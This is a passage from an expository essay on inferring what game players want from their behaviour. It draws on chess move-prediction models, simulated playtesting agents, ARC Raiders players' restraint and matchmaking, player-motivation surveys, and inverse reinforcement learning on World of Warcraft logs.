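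Achievements probably explain completionists' goals less well than most other players'. Jakobsson thinks completionists had always put this kind of work into games, and achievements made it visible. Players also go beyond what achievements require. PC Gamer's *Watch an amazing combined no-gold pacifist Spelunky run* reports that *Spelunky*'s creator, Derek Yu, jokingly asked whether anyone had finished the game without collecting gold or attacking anything. Within days, a player called krille71 posted a video of such a run. The "Low Scorer" achievement covers only the gold, so it cannot be the whole reason for the run, although Yu's question may have been part of it.

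A researcher could test whether achievements reflect existing wishes or create new ones when a developer adds them to a game people have played for years. If players were already finishing without gold, the new badge would reflect a wish they already had. If almost nobody did so until the badge appeared, it probably created the wish, or at least players learned from it that the feat was possible. Anyone who infers wants from behaviour faces the same problem when scores change what people value. Hsu went on to unlock every achievement in *Call of Duty: Modern Warfare 2* and said that he had tortured himself to do it. He later said of achievements in general, "I love them but they're a curse."

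## Playing style in chess and in simulated players

An achievement shows what a player managed to do, but usually not how they played. Two chess players may win equally often, though one attacks the enemy king and the other trades pieces and waits for a small mistake. Attacking may be part of what the first player wants, if they enjoy it enough to give up some wins for it. Or they may want only to win, and attack because they learned to play that way or believe it works best.

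Chess is convenient for looking for the difference because the visible score is the result of the game, and websites keep move-by-move records of billions of games.

### Predicting human moves

Most chess programs look for the best move. In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020) instead tried to predict the move a person would play. They trained a neural network called Maia on games from Lichess, a free chess site where the average rating is about 1500. They made nine versions, one for each 100-point band of player ratings from 1100 to 1900, and trained each on 12 million games.

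The test used about 500,000 positions per rating band, leaving out the first five moves by each side and any move made with under 30 seconds on the clock. Maia predicted the human move 46% to 53% of the time. Stockfish, one of the strongest conventional chess programs, did so 33% to 41% of the time, and Leela, which learned by playing against itself, reached 46% at best. Each version of Maia was most accurate for players rated close to those it had learned from.

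Maia also predicted serious mistakes better than Leela did. Players' mistakes must therefore follow patterns that a low β alone would miss.

### Recognizing individual players

McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess*, adapted Maia to 400 individual players who had each played at least 20,000 games. The personal models predicted their players' moves 4 to 5 percentage points more accurately than the best general version of Maia.

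The researchers then used the models to identify players from their moves. They took 100 games by one of the 400 players, ran all 400 models on them, and picked the model that predicted the most moves. This identified the right player 98% of the time. Random guessing would succeed 0.25% of the time, and a method based only on how much each move worsened the player's position never got above 1.4%.

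A small advantage in prediction is enough to identify a player because it adds up over many moves. Suppose 100 games contain 3,000 moves by the player, and that the right model predicts 55% of them while a wrong one predicts 50%. The right model will get about 1,650 correct and the wrong one about 1,500. Chance typically shifts each total by only about 27, so the wrong model will rarely predict more moves correctly than the right one. A player can therefore be easy to recognize even if they play like everyone else most of the time.

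Training a separate model for every player is slow. *Detecting Individual Decision-Making Style* (McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues, 2022) instead used a single network that turns each game into a list of 512 numbers and averages the lists for each player. The network was trained on 63.7 million games by 16,181 players. The researchers then tested whether it could use 100 games by a player outside the training data to identify that player among 2,844 candidates, each represented by another 100 games.

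Using only moves from the fifteenth onward, the network identified the player correctly 86% of the time, compared with 24% for a baseline that compared five consecutive moves from each game. With whole games, the network reached 98%, but the baseline reached 93%, so a player's first few moves are nearly enough to identify them. The network was still right 93% of the time when all the candidates had ratings close to 1900, so it was not just measuring skill.

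### Work on individual players since 2024

Newer methods need far less data than earlier personal models, which needed about 5,000 games to show a benefit. In *Learning to Imitate with Less*, Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2025) took Maia-2, a 2024 model that covers all skill levels, and trained it further on people with long playing histories. To model a newcomer, they found the most similar of these people and adjusted from there. With 20 games by the newcomer, this raised accuracy from 51.5% to 53.2%. The part of the system that finds similar players could also pick the right person out of 1,100 candidates 89% of the time.

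In *Generative Modeling of Individual Behavior at Scale*, Omi, Caccia and colleagues (2025) extended player recognition to 47,864 chess players, with 94.4% accuracy from 100 games. They also identified players of *Rocket League*, a football game played with cars, 86.7% of the time among 2,000 candidates. Their method describes each player by a *style vector*, a list of numbers that a model can use to play in that person's style. To make a simulated player more aggressive, for example, the researchers averaged the vectors of players whose moves put kings in danger, subtracted the average for all players, and added the difference to the simulated player's vector.

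General prediction has improved too. *Chessformer* (2026) introduced Maia-3, which learned from fast Lichess games played between January 2023 and July 2025. Hanna (2026) reports in *Amadeus* that Maia-3's accuracy is 57.1%, though the test positions differ from those used for the first Maia.

Individual models help much less with very strong players. *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (Sogliuzzo, Rautureau and Piette, 2026) adapted Maia-2 to 16 leading players of the twentieth century, including Bobby Fischer and Garry Kasparov, and raised accuracy only from 45.0% to 45.5%. *Matilda* (Carlson, 2026) combined Maia-3 with Stockfish analysis and tested the result on players rated above 2500. Adding the player's identity reduced prediction error by only about 0.4%. For players above 3000, the version with Stockfish had about 22% less error than Maia-3 alone, even without the player's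 identity. Much of what Maia-3 did not capture about these players was apparently their ability to calculate good moves, as one would expect of people trying to win.

Hanna's own experiment suggests that elite players do differ in their openings. He modelled eight of them, including Magnus Carlsen, using only their games against players outside the group. He then made the models play one another and compared those games with 1,609 real games among the eight. One of his methods reduced the distance between the simulated and real mix of openings from 0.55 to 0.44, where 0 is a perfect match. The distance for wins, draws and losses stayed at 0.16. Part of the improvement in openings may come from the small number of real games, but of the 40,320 ways to pair the eight models with the eight players, the correct pairing matched the real openings best.

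### Why a recognizable style may not be a preference

*Mixture of Masters* (2026) describes players' consistent tendencies as "behavioral fingerprints". The comparison is useful because tendencies, like fingerprints, can identify a player who did not choose them.

Someone who only wants to win has good reason to keep playing the openings they know well, but the choice of opening can greatly affect their profile. In the 2,844-candidate study, McIlroy-Young and colleagues split individual players' games as White by whether the player opened with the king's pawn or the queen's pawn. On average, one player's two profiles were as far apart as the profiles of different people. The players probably had the same goal whichever pawn they moved first.

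A blind spot also makes a player recognizable. In their 400-player study, McIlroy-Young and colleagues repeated the test using only blunders, defined as moves that cut the player's chance of winning by more than 10 percentage points. Accuracy rose slightly, from 98.3% to 98.9%. Players presumably did not want to make most of these moves. But the definition also includes deliberate sacrifices that fail, so some "blunders" may have been moves the player enjoyed.

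A taste for sacrifices would be a real preference, but it can look exactly like a false belief. Suppose a player can either make a quiet move and win 60% of the time, or sacrifice a piece and win 50% of the time. The player chooses the sacrifice in 70% of such positions. If β is 10 and a certain win is worth 1, a Boltzmann-rational player behaves like this when the sacrifice seems worth about 0.08 more than the quiet move, because

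ln(0.7 / 0.3) / 10 ≈ 0.08

The sacrifice is worth 0.10 less in winning chances alone, so the observer has to explain a gap of about 0.18. The player may enjoy sacrificing as much as an extra 18 percentage points of winning chances, or may care only about winning and overestimate the sacrifice's winning chances by 18 points. Both explanations predict the same moves in the same proportions, so more games of the same kind will not distinguish them.

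Showing the player an analysis of the position might distinguish a false belief from a taste for sacrifices, since it should correct the belief but leave the taste alone. This works only if the analysis gives the right winning chances for games between people. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg estimated winning chances by checking how often Lichess players won from positions that Stockfish had rated equally good. That is sensible on average, but it treats calm and complicated positions alike. If defenders often make mistakes in complicated positions, a sacrifice that seems to lower the player's winning chances by 10 percentage points may not lower them at all.

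None of these chess studies tests whether players knowingly accept a lower chance of winning for a more attractive or complicated game. Omi and colleagues measured how far players' moves endangered kings, but not how many fewer games they won as a result. Two other findings come closer: adults enjoyed online chess more against stronger opponents, and students chose to replay the sword-fighting game they had narrowly won. But these findings are about which contests people like, not which moves they make during a contest.

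A direct test would need players who face the same choice repeatedly and know how often each move wins at their level. If a player kept choosing a move that wins 50% of the time over one that wins 55%, that would be good evidence that they wanted something besides winning and were willing to give up about five wins in every hundred games for it.

### Building styles for game testing

A simulated player's reward is known because a programmer wrote it. Game developers use these players to find faults in a level or to check that a map doesn't disadvantage one playing style. Cilan and Özgövde (2025), in *UBCL*, describe two earlier systems for creating them, both by Le Pelletier de Woillemont and colleagues. The first, CARI, gives a program weights that determine how much each kind of behaviour is worth. The second, CARMI, uses human data as a reference to keep the resulting styles consistent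 with how people play.

In Cilan and Özgövde's version of CARI, the reward at each step is a weighted sum

r = w₁b₁ + w₂b₂ + … + wₙbₙ

where each b measures some behaviour and each w is its weight. The program practises with many random sets of weights, so a developer can later change its style without training it again. Weights are a blunt tool, however. Suppose a program can earn any mixture of its points from kills and coins, and that the weights are 0.6 for the share from kills and 0.4 for the share from coins. If k is the share from kills, the reward is 0.6k + 0.4(1 − k), or 0.4 + 0.2k. This is highest when k is 1, so a mild preference for kills produces a player who does nothing but kill.

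Uniform Behavior Conditioned Learning (UBCL) replaces the weights with a target. Cilan and Özgövde built a game in which two teams of two collect coins and diamonds and attack each other. Coins are safe and common, while diamonds are worth more but appear near roaming characters that kill on contact. They describe a player's style with six numbers between 0 and 1. Three are the shares of the player's score that come from coins, diamonds and kills. The others measure total score, average distance from the teammate and how much of the map the player has visited.

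At the start of each practice game, every simulated player receives a random target for the six numbers. It can see both the target and its own current numbers, and its reward at each step is

r = λ · (previous distance to target − current distance to target) / (length of target)

The distance is measured in a straight line, and λ is a constant set to 10. Dividing by the target's length (its distance from zero) makes the total reward the same for every style. Otherwise, the program would learn extreme styles best because they would earn more reward.

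Suppose that only two numbers matter, and that the target is to visit 60% of the map and earn 80% of the maximum score. The length of this target is 1. When the program has visited 30% of the map and earned 40% of the maximum score, it is 0.5 away from the target. If it explores until it has visited 60% of the map without scoring, the distance falls to 0.4 and it earns a reward of 1. If it goes on to visit 90%, the distance rises back to 0.5 and it loses 1. The program is therefore rewarded for exploring until it reaches the target share of the map and penalized for exploring further.

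Cilan and Özgövde trained the program for about 200 million steps, equivalent to 5,500 hours of play, without any human data. They then gave it fixed targets, such as an aggressive player or an explorer, and its average behaviour over 50 games generally came close to each target. Over a larger set of 1,250 games, it was most accurate on the measures related to scoring and least accurate on distance from its teammate, which depends partly on what the teammate is trying to do. It also tended to move more than the target required.

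They also compared UBCL with CARI and with a program trained only to score points. Over 1,000 games, the points-only program showed a narrow range of behaviour, CARI mostly produced extreme styles, and UBCL produced both extreme and moderate ones. This shows that a developer can request a wide range of styles from UBCL and usually get something close, at least in this game. Cilan and Özgövde leave a study with human players for future work, so the comparison does not show whether these styles resemble those of people. This gap is common in the field, and Luo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era*, count validated models of players among its less established parts.

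### Reproducing a style without explaining it

A developer can calculate the same six numbers for a human player and give them to UBCL as a target. Cilan and Özgövde suggest using this to replace a player who disconnects during an online game. Like the robot that copies a driver, the replacement only has to behave like the player. The fact that it tries to match six numbers is no reason to think the player was trying to do so.

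The points-only program's behaviour resembled that of UBCL when UBCL's target was a "collector", a player who gets most of their score from diamonds. Although UBCL was rewarded for matching a description rather than for scoring points, an observer with only the six averages could easily mistake one program for the other.

Changing the game could distinguish the two programs. If coins became as valuable as diamonds and both programs had time to adapt, the points-only program should switch to coins, which are safer. The UBCL program should keep going after diamonds, because its target is still to get most of its score from them. A human collector might do either, depending on whether they had wanted the points or enjoyed the danger.

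Whether a model reproduces a player's style also depends on how style is measured. When Sogliuzzo and colleagues added a search through possible future moves to their models of famous players, the share of individual moves the models predicted correctly fell from 45.5% to 26.3%. Yet the models' moves as a whole looked more like the player's, with the average divergence falling from 0.141 to 0.101. The researchers warn that the search may simply have smoothed out differences. Neither measure shows what Fischer or Kasparov enjoyed about chess.

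Fitting the reward to real people, as researchers have done with *World of Warcraft* players, makes it more relevant to them. But in chess, a fitted weight on sacrifices could still reflect either enjoyment or a mistaken belief that sacrifices win games. The difference would matter to a coach, because a player with the mistaken belief would want to be corrected, while one who enjoys sacrifices may already know that they reduce the chance of winning.

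## Players who decline to fight in ARC Raiders

In *ARC Raiders*, an online shooter that Embark Studios released in October 2025, many players leave strangers alone instead of fighting them. Both players can do well this way, unlike in chess, where one player's win is the other's loss and nobody gains by sparing an opponent.

Players enter a large map, alone or in squads of up to three, to collect loot among hostile machines, and then have to reach an exit. Each map has about 21 players, according to Tampere University. Any player may shoot another and take what the other is carrying. Players who die lose everything except what they had put in a few protected slots, though they can limit the risk by starting with a free set of basic equipment (Rodriguez, 2025, *How ARC Raiders lets you thrive in a post-apocalyptic world*). The nearest thing to a visible score is the value of the loot a player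 gets out with.

### How many players hold their fire

PC Gamer's *Over half of Arc Raiders players on Steam have barely engaged* reports that two weeks after release, 81.3% of players on Steam had the achievement for knocking out another player and 42.3% had the one for knocking out ten. So about 19% had never knocked anyone out. But the figures include everyone who had launched the game, and only about 90% had finished the tutorial and done a modest amount of damage to the machines. If hardly anyone knocked out a player before getting that far, about half of the 19% had barely started playing.

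The figures had changed little by spring 2026. 80 Level's *ARC Raiders Players Are Choosing Cooperation over Conflict* reports that Embark told the Guardian one in five players had never eliminated another, and half had done so fewer than ten times. If inexperience were the whole explanation, the share with no knock-outs should have fallen as people played more. But a steady supply of beginners could have hidden a fall, since sales grew from four million in the first two weeks to 14 million by March (Unreal Engine, 2026).

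Embark also told the Guardian that about 30% of players focus on fighting other players, 30% focus on the machines and 40% mix the two, according to PC Gamer's *About 30% of Arc Raiders players focus on PvE*. Newer figures in Embark Studios' *We’re testing a PvE Toggle* (September 2026) classed 37% of players as friendly, 27% as mixed and 34% as purely interested in fighting players. The friendly group had grown steadily since launch, while the fighters' share had stayed the same.

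Knock-outs are a poor measure of aggression. The PC Gamer writer got the achievement for ten of them after 35 hours, almost entirely by shooting back at attackers. In GamesRadar+'s *It's emboldened us to keep going*, Virgil Watkins, the game's design lead, describes the opposite case, in which a bad player attacks, misses every shot and dies, and the defender gets the only knock-out. Some of the 19% may therefore be unskilled attackers. Embark records who shoots first, which would be a better measure, but the public achievement figures do not include it.

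### Six explanations

There are at least six reasons why a player might not shoot a stranger, and they predict different behaviour.

| Explanation | What the player should do |
|---|---|
| Kindness | Spare strangers even when robbing them would be safe and profitable |
| Wish for company | Talk to strangers and stay with them, but less so when already playing with friends |
| Fear of losing loot | Fight more when carrying little |
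| Low skill | Fight more as their aim improves |
| Too few hours played | Knock out more players simply by playing longer |
| Expected reciprocity | Hold fire among peaceful strangers and shoot first among hostile ones |

Only kindness and the wish for company are clearly aims other than loot. The rest could apply to someone who cares about nothing else.

There is some evidence that players avoid fights because they fear loss. GamingBolt's *ARC Raiders Team is Testing PvE Toggle* reports that Aleksander Grøndal, the executive producer, spoke of "dad gamers", who have little time and dislike losing their progress to other players. Watkins says that people using the free equipment play more recklessly because they have nothing at stake, though reckless people may also be more likely to choose it. When Embark offered a reward that depended on owning 5 million coins' worth of possessions, some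 players felt that they should use only their worst guns or the free equipment to protect their score.

Over 95% of players use the voice chat, which only people nearby can hear, and this is evidence that they want company. Patrick Söderlund, Embark's chief executive, thinks players want connections they can't easily find elsewhere, according to a news report on updategamers. Some conversations get surprisingly personal. But voice chat is also the easiest way to persuade a stranger not to shoot, or to put them off their guard before robbing them.

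Kindness is harder to establish. The Epic Games Store's *ARC Raiders* page reports that 36% of players there have the "Heart of Gold" badge, which requires being thanked ten times by other players. Helping someone often takes time or uses up supplies, so the badge is better evidence of goodwill than not shooting is, although some players may have helped others in order to get it.

A few players make restraint an explicit aim. *ARC Raiders, An Evolving Playerbase, And Unexpected Optimism*, published by Sprites and Dice, describes its writer's pride in having killed nobody in the first week. For this player, not having the achievement is a success, as a low score was for NotEntirelySure. A week is too short to show whether the player would keep to the rule when faced with a very tempting target.

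### Solo players and squads

Embark says solo players are often friendlier than players in squads of three or more, according to the same updategamers report. A wish for company would explain this, since squad members already have someone to talk to. Fear of loss would also explain it, because a player with two teammates nearby is less likely to lose a fight and everything they are carrying.

Squads could also look more aggressive than solo players even if each player were just as peaceful in a squad as alone. Suppose each player independently has a 90% chance of holding fire, and a single shot starts a fight. Two solo players will part peacefully 81% of the time (0.9²), but two squads of three will do so only 53% of the time (0.9⁶).

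Following the same people in both settings would help, because those who choose to play alone may differ from those who bring friends. The PC Gamer writer, for example, took part in an unprovoked attack only once, in a group, after friends decided to start one. Other players evidently behave differently in the two settings too, since some worried that their violent matches in trios would affect whom they met when playing alone, according to PC Gamer's *Embark dispels myths about Arc Raiders' aggression-based matchmaking*.

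### When peaceful play pays

A player who cares only about loot may still have good reason not to shoot. Suppose two strangers meet, each carrying 20,000 coins' worth of loot, and whoever shoots first wins 60% of the time. The winner uses up supplies and can't carry everything, so they gain only 10,000, while the loser loses all 20,000. On average, shooting first is worth

0.6 × 10,000 − 0.4 × 20,000 = −2,000 coins.

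If the player holds fire, the stranger attacks with probability q, and the player then wins only 40% of the time. Holding fire is worth

q × (0.4 × 10,000 − 0.6 × 20,000) = −8,000q coins.

Holding fire is therefore better whenever q is below a quarter. It costs 800 coins on average if one stranger in ten attacks and 4,000 if half of them do, compared with 2,000 for shooting first.

The peaceful player was avoiding a bad bet, but an observer who noticed only the 10,000 coins to be won would think the player was making a generous sacrifice. The numbers are invented, but Embark says friendly players do escape with their loot more often and earn more. Those players may also be more careful in general, so an aggressive player would not necessarily earn more by becoming peaceful.

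Cooperation can also be in a player's own interest. According to Tampere University's description, players need one another's help to defeat the largest machines, the Queen and the Matriarch. When Embark introduced the Matriarch, Grøndal saw everyone on a server stop shooting one another within 30 seconds and attack the machine instead. This surprised him, but players who wanted only the loot would also have had reason to cooperate.

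Sparing strangers would be better evidence of kindness in players who are good at fighting, because a beginner may give up nothing by holding fire. Suppose an expert wins 80% of fights when shooting first and 60% when the other player does. Shooting first now gains 4,000 coins on average, while holding fire loses 200 if one stranger in ten attacks. An expert who knows these odds and still spares strangers gives up about 4,200 coins each time.

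The example also has two stable outcomes, because a player who wants loot should do what everyone else does, whether that is staying peaceful or shooting on sight. Two groups of people who want the same things could therefore develop opposite habits. Something like this may have happened at Embark. In GamesRadar+'s *Arc Raiders players down each other a "surprisingly low" amount*, Embark's art director, Robert Sammelin, says the developers were "way worse people than the community" when they tested the game on one another.

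*Marathon*, a 2026 game in the same genre by the American studio Bungie, has a ruthless community. The A.V. Club's *Criminologists baffled by Arc Raiders players’ behavior* attributes much of the difference from *ARC Raiders* to design. *Marathon* gives players missions to hunt one another and little room to store valuables between matches, while players in *ARC Raiders* gain less from robbery because even easily found weapons are powerful. But trust in *Marathon* remained scarce even after Bungie began rewarding players for escaping with strangers, as one would expect if each player still thought the others would shoot.

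### Matchmaking by play style

Players do not meet a random sample of strangers. In January 2026 Söderlund said that Embark matches people partly by "how prone you are to PvP or PvE", meaning fighting players or machines (PC Gamer, *Arc Raiders dev says it uses 'aggression-based matchmaking'*). *Embark Studios Confirms* (Parreno, 2026) reports that he said the system was about a week old. But Rodriguez had described matching by similar play style just before the release, so some form of it may already have influenced the November figures.

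Watkins says the system gives more weight to some matches than others but never creates a purely peaceful or purely violent one. It takes account of whether people fight other players but doesn't infer their intentions. He calls the data "a bit of a blunt instrument" and doesn't mind if players change their behaviour to get calmer matches.

Holding fire can therefore earn a player more coins over time. In the example, moving from matches where one stranger in ten attacks to matches where half do would cost an ordinary player 1,200 coins per meeting, even if they then switched to shooting first. A robbery that brought in an extra 5,000 coins would lose the player coins overall if it led to five meetings in the more hostile matches. Embark has not said how quickly a player's matches change, so nobody outside the company can calculate this with real numbers.

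Matchmaking could also make two players with the same goal behave differently. Suppose both want only loot, but one meets several attackers on the first evening and fights back. The game may then match that player with more hostile opponents, which is a good reason to shoot first. The other player meets peaceful opponents and has little reason to attack them. After a month, an observer who ignored the matchmaking would conclude that one player enjoyed violence and the other was kind.

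Fighting is weak evidence of wanting to fight. Embark found that 40% of the players it classes as interested only in fighting other players would like fewer hostile encounters. Some may shoot first because they expect others to, though some may just dislike being attacked.

Players have tried to punish betrayal themselves. In late 2025, someone set up a website where players could report those who had betrayed them. After accusations that the site exposed players, its creator filled it with made-up data and called it satire, according to 404 Media's *Arc Raiders ‘Watchlist’ Names and Shames Backstabbing Players* (2025). In a game with millions of players, a robber has little reason to fear meeting the same victim again, but matchmaking gives players a reason to behave well even towards strangers they will never see again.

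Players' own experiments are hard to interpret. PC Guide's *Arc Raiders players are much friendlier on PC* describes an informal test in which two people counted their encounters for a week. The PC player met 172 others, and 57 of them attacked him, including ten who first pretended to be friendly. These figures cover only one person's matches, and his own earlier behaviour may have helped determine whom he met.

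### A week without robbery

From 13 to 20 October 2026, Embark let players choose rounds in which they could not hurt one another. It lowered the value of the loot in these rounds and raised it slightly in ordinary ones, because it expected players to escape more often when they could not attack each other. *ARC Raiders Concludes PvE Test Run and Confirms Next Steps* (Connolly, 2026) reports that players completed more than 30 million of these rounds.

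The number shows that many players were interested in the safe matches, but not why. Someone who feared losing loot or wanted to chat with strangers in peace would choose them. Even a player who cared only about profit might choose them if the extra safety made up for the poorer loot. To tell these players apart, Embark could keep lowering the loot and see who stayed after the safe matches had clearly become less profitable.

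Players in the safe matches could not harm each other, so they also could not choose to spare anyone. Players who valued that choice would have lost something that players who only wanted safety would not miss. *ARC Raiders' PvE Test Has Some Players Missing the Threat* (Kicevski, 2026) reports that some players did miss the danger, though they may have missed the excitement or the fights rather than the choice not to shoot. Embark called the test polarizing. In late October, it was still deciding whether to bring the option back permanently, according to VGC's *After experimenting with a PvE mode* (2026).

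Grøndal says that a neurology professor and a criminologist have contacted him about the players' behaviour, but there does not yet seem to be a published academic study of it. A laboratory experiment on a different game shows what such a study could add. In the centipede game, two people take turns choosing whether to take the larger share of a growing sum, which ends the game, or to pass. Some pairs in the experiment could reach an even split by passing all the way to the end, and many of them tried to. *The prospect of a fair outcome triggers prosocial behaviour* (2026) reports that people who departed from self-interest also scored as more concerned for others on a separate measure. The researchers knew what each choice paid and had evidence of people's motives from outside the game, neither of which the knock-out figures for *ARC Raiders* provide.

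## Motives in surveys and in World of Warcraft logs

The simplest evidence about motives from outside a game is what players say about themselves. From November 1989 to May 1990, experienced players of a British MUD, a text-based online world shared by many people, debated on a bulletin board what people want from such games. About 15 of them did most of the arguing, and perhaps another 15 joined in. In *Hearts, Clubs, Diamonds, Spades*, Richard Bartle, the game's senior administrator, uses that debate to sort players into four types. Achievers want treasure, points and levels. Explorers want to learn what is in the world and how it works. Socialisers want to get to know people, and killers want to impose themselves on other players, usually by attacking them.

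Only achievers want the visible score for its own sake, but all four types collect points. Killers need them to become strong enough to attack, and socialisers need them to unlock spells for talking to people. Explorers may need them to reach a new area, though they think "anyone with half a brain" could score points. Achievers also explore to find treasure and chat to learn where it is. An observer who saw only a few minutes of play could easily misclassify any of these players.

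This theory of what players want was based on only thirty experts on one game. *Motivations of Play in MMORPGs* (Yee, 2005) tested it on about 3,000 players of *EverQuest*, *Ultima Online* and similar games. These massively multiplayer online role-playing games (MMORPGs) are the graphical successors of MUDs. The players answered 40 questions, such as how important it was to them to level up as fast as possible. Yee then used factor analysis, which finds groups of questions that people tend to answer alike.

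The answers fell into ten motives in three groups. Achievement covers advancement, competition and an interest in the game's mechanics. The social group covers chatting, close relationships and teamwork, while immersion covers discovery, role-playing, customizing a character and escapism. The correlations between the three groups were below 0.10, so a player who cared a lot about achievement was about as likely as anyone else to care about the social side of the game. Bartle's explorers did not form a single type. Interest in mechanics was associated with achievement, probably because people study the numbers to build a stronger character, and enjoyment of discovery was associated with immersion.

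Yee acknowledges that the result depends on which questions the survey includes. *The Demographics, Motivations, and Derived Experiences of Users* (Yee, 2006) reports another survey, of 30,000 players, which found five motives instead of ten. In that survey, escapism was a separate motive, like achievement, rather than part of immersion.

### What players enjoy and how much they play

Ryan, Rigby and Przybylski (2006), in *The Motivational Pull of Video Games*, object that lists like these mostly describe what current games offer. They start instead from *self-determination theory*, a general psychological theory that people are drawn to activities that satisfy three needs: autonomy (acting by choice), competence (being effective) and relatedness (feeling connected to others).

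In the first study, 89 students played *Super Mario 64* for 20 minutes. Those who felt more autonomy and competence enjoyed it more. When the students were then given a choice, 31 kept playing and 54 switched to a game they had only read about. Students who had felt competent were more likely to stay, but autonomy made no clear difference. In two more studies that compared several games, with 50 and 58 students, the students preferred the games in which they felt more autonomy and competence.

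The fourth study surveyed 730 members of an online community about multiplayer games. Satisfaction of each of the three needs was associated with more enjoyment and with plans to keep playing longer. Ryan and his co-authors also asked about Yee's three groups of motives. Together with gender, the needs and motives accounted for 45% of the variation in enjoyment but only 11% of the variation in weekly hours. Players with a strong achievement motive played more hours and were in a worse mood afterwards, and they did not enjoy the game more once the other measures were taken into account. Hours played would therefore be a misleading measure of these players' enjoyment.

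Even the strong link with enjoyment may be partly due to the wording, since one autonomy question asked whether players did things because they were interesting, and one enjoyment question asked whether the game was boring. The theory is very popular in games research, but *Self-Determination Theory and HCI Games Research* (2024), a review of 259 works, found that most of them apply it only superficially.

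A better test compares players' feelings with a record of what they did next. Ballou, Földes and colleagues (2026) did this in *All BANG, little buck*. They surveyed 555 American adults daily for 30 days and collected their playing times from Nintendo, Xbox and Steam. (Przybylski, who worked on the 2006 studies, is a co-author.) On average, people played within 24 hours of 51.6% of the surveys. When someone rated their latest session one point higher than usual on a seven-point scale of need satisfaction, the estimated chance of playing in that period rose to about 52.6%. The data are consistent with no effect, and the top of the margin of error would put the chance at only about 55%.

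The same paper examines 101,602 sessions of *PowerWash Simulator*, in which players clean things with a pressure washer and occasionally rate how they feel on a ten-point scale. Sessions with ratings at the top of the scale were about six minutes longer than those with ratings at the bottom, again too small a difference to distinguish from zero. Players did come back a little sooner after more satisfying sessions.

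Ballou and colleagues suggest that habit and recent rewards may affect when people play more than needs do, or that a satisfying session may leave people content to stop for a while. The second explanation would fit the *Little Alchemy 2* players who tended to quit after a success. These results concern how much people play from day to day, so needs may still influence which game people choose or what they do in it.

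### Predicting questionnaire answers from play

Players' actions in a game may be more informative than how soon they return to it. Melhart, Azadvar and colleagues tested this in *Your Gameplay Says It All* (2019), using *Tom Clancy's The Division*, a Ubisoft online shooter in which players level up, complete missions and can enter a "Dark Zone" where they may rob one another. They had play records for 443 people from 2016 to 2018. In 2018 the same people answered a 24-item questionnaire about autonomy, competence, relatedness and *presence*, the feeling of being inside the game world. After removing incomplete, faulty and extreme records, the researchers had 298 players left.

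The researchers described each player with 26 measures, such as total hours, hours in a group and missions completed, plus four labels for playing style. They then compared players in pairs. If one player has 400 hours and 50 missions and another has 100 hours and 40 missions, the difference is 300 hours and 10 missions. A program learned from many such differences to predict which player in a pair gave the higher score for, say, competence. The researchers left out pairs whose scores were nearly equal.

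Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Predictions from the four style labels alone were right 57% of the time on average, compared with 79% for the 26 measures and about 80% for everything together. These averages are fairer than the 92% to 94% that the paper's summary emphasizes and describes as near certainty, because the higher figure comes from the best of ten test groups. Each group had about 30 players, so some would have been easier by chance. Even the averages may be slightly high, because the researchers chose the program's settings for their performance and do not describe a further test on new players.

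An 80% success rate is still a strong result, and it need not conflict with the weak links that Ballou and colleagues found, because the two groups asked different questions. Ballou's group tried to predict whether a person would play anything in the next day, while Melhart and colleagues compared different people's histories in a single game. Total playing time and completed missions were important in separating high scorers from low scorers. People who like a game tend to play it more, so the program may have learned to identify people who like the game.

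The questionnaire also asks what players got from the game, which is not always what they wanted. Someone can feel highly competent but play mainly to spend time with friends. Levels are also a poor guide to satisfaction. Among the ten players the program placed lowest for competence, many had reached the maximum level faster than average. Melhart and his co-authors think these players were rushing through the game.

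### Inferring motives from movements

In *Beyond Winning and Losing*, Wang, Sun and Zheng (2018) used inverse reinforcement learning to infer motives from a play log rather than a questionnaire. The log came from *World of Warcraft*, an MMORPG in which players fight monsters, complete quests and join guilds, which are lasting groups of players. It covers more than 70,000 players on one server from 2006 to 2009. Every ten minutes, it recorded each character's location and details such as level, class and guild.

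The method treats each ten-minute step as a choice between staying in the same zone of the game world and moving to another. A character may have a few zones to choose from or more than a hundred, depending on its level. Wang and his co-authors assume that players choose zones to satisfy some mixture of five of Yee's motives, and they measure each motive using data from the log.

| Motive | What Yee's questions ask about | What Wang and colleagues measure |
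|---|---|---|
| Advancement | Levelling up, wealth, rare items and power | Levelling speed, relative to the average player |
| Competition | Competing with, dominating and annoying other players | Visits to battlegrounds and arenas |
| Relationship | Meaningful conversations and support with real-life problems | Time in the current guild |
| Teamwork | Playing in a group instead of alone | Recent visits to zones with features for group play |
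| Escapism | Relaxing and avoiding real-life worries | Length of the recent session and number of days in a row with a login |

The next step is to work out how good each move would be for a player who had only one of these motives. This is the quantity Q from Boltzmann rationality, calculated five times with five different rewards. For each motive, a neural network learns values that satisfy

Q(s, a) = r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)

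Here s is the player's situation, a is the move, r is the immediate reward and s′ is the situation that follows. The last term is the value of the best move in that new situation, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose γ is 0.9, entering a dungeon immediately brings 1 unit of teamwork, and the best next move is worth 10. Entering the dungeon is then worth 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10. The network can learn these values from old records, so the researchers did not need a working copy of the game to experiment on.

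The last step is to find the mixture of motives that best explains the moves. Each motive gets a weight w of zero or more, and the weights add up to 1. If every player always made the best move, the weighted value of the chosen move a would be at least as high as that of any alternative a′. Real players make mistakes, so Wang and his co-authors allow each move a shortfall ξ:

w₁Q₁(s, a) + … + w₅Q₅(s, a) ≥ w₁Q₁(s, a′) + … + w₅Q₅(s, a′) − ξ

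They then look for the weights that minimize the sum of the shortfalls. This is a *linear program*, a standard kind of problem that computers solve quickly.

Suppose, for example, that a player has only two motives, advancement with weight w and teamwork with weight 1 − w. The player first chooses a quest over a dungeon, when the quest is worth 2 more for advancement and 2 less for teamwork. This choice involves no shortfall if 2w − 2(1 − w) is at least zero, so w must be at least 0.5. Later the player chooses a dungeon that is worth 1 less for advancement and 3 more for teamwork, which requires w to be at most 0.75. Any weight from 0.5 to 0.75 explains both choices with no shortfall, and more choices would usually narrow the range.

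Across all players, the weights were 0.40 for advancement, 0.21 for relationship, 0.16 for teamwork, 0.12 for escapism and 0.10 for competition. Wang and his co-authors interpret these weights as shares of players' total motivation, so advancement would make up 40% of it.

### What the weights depend on

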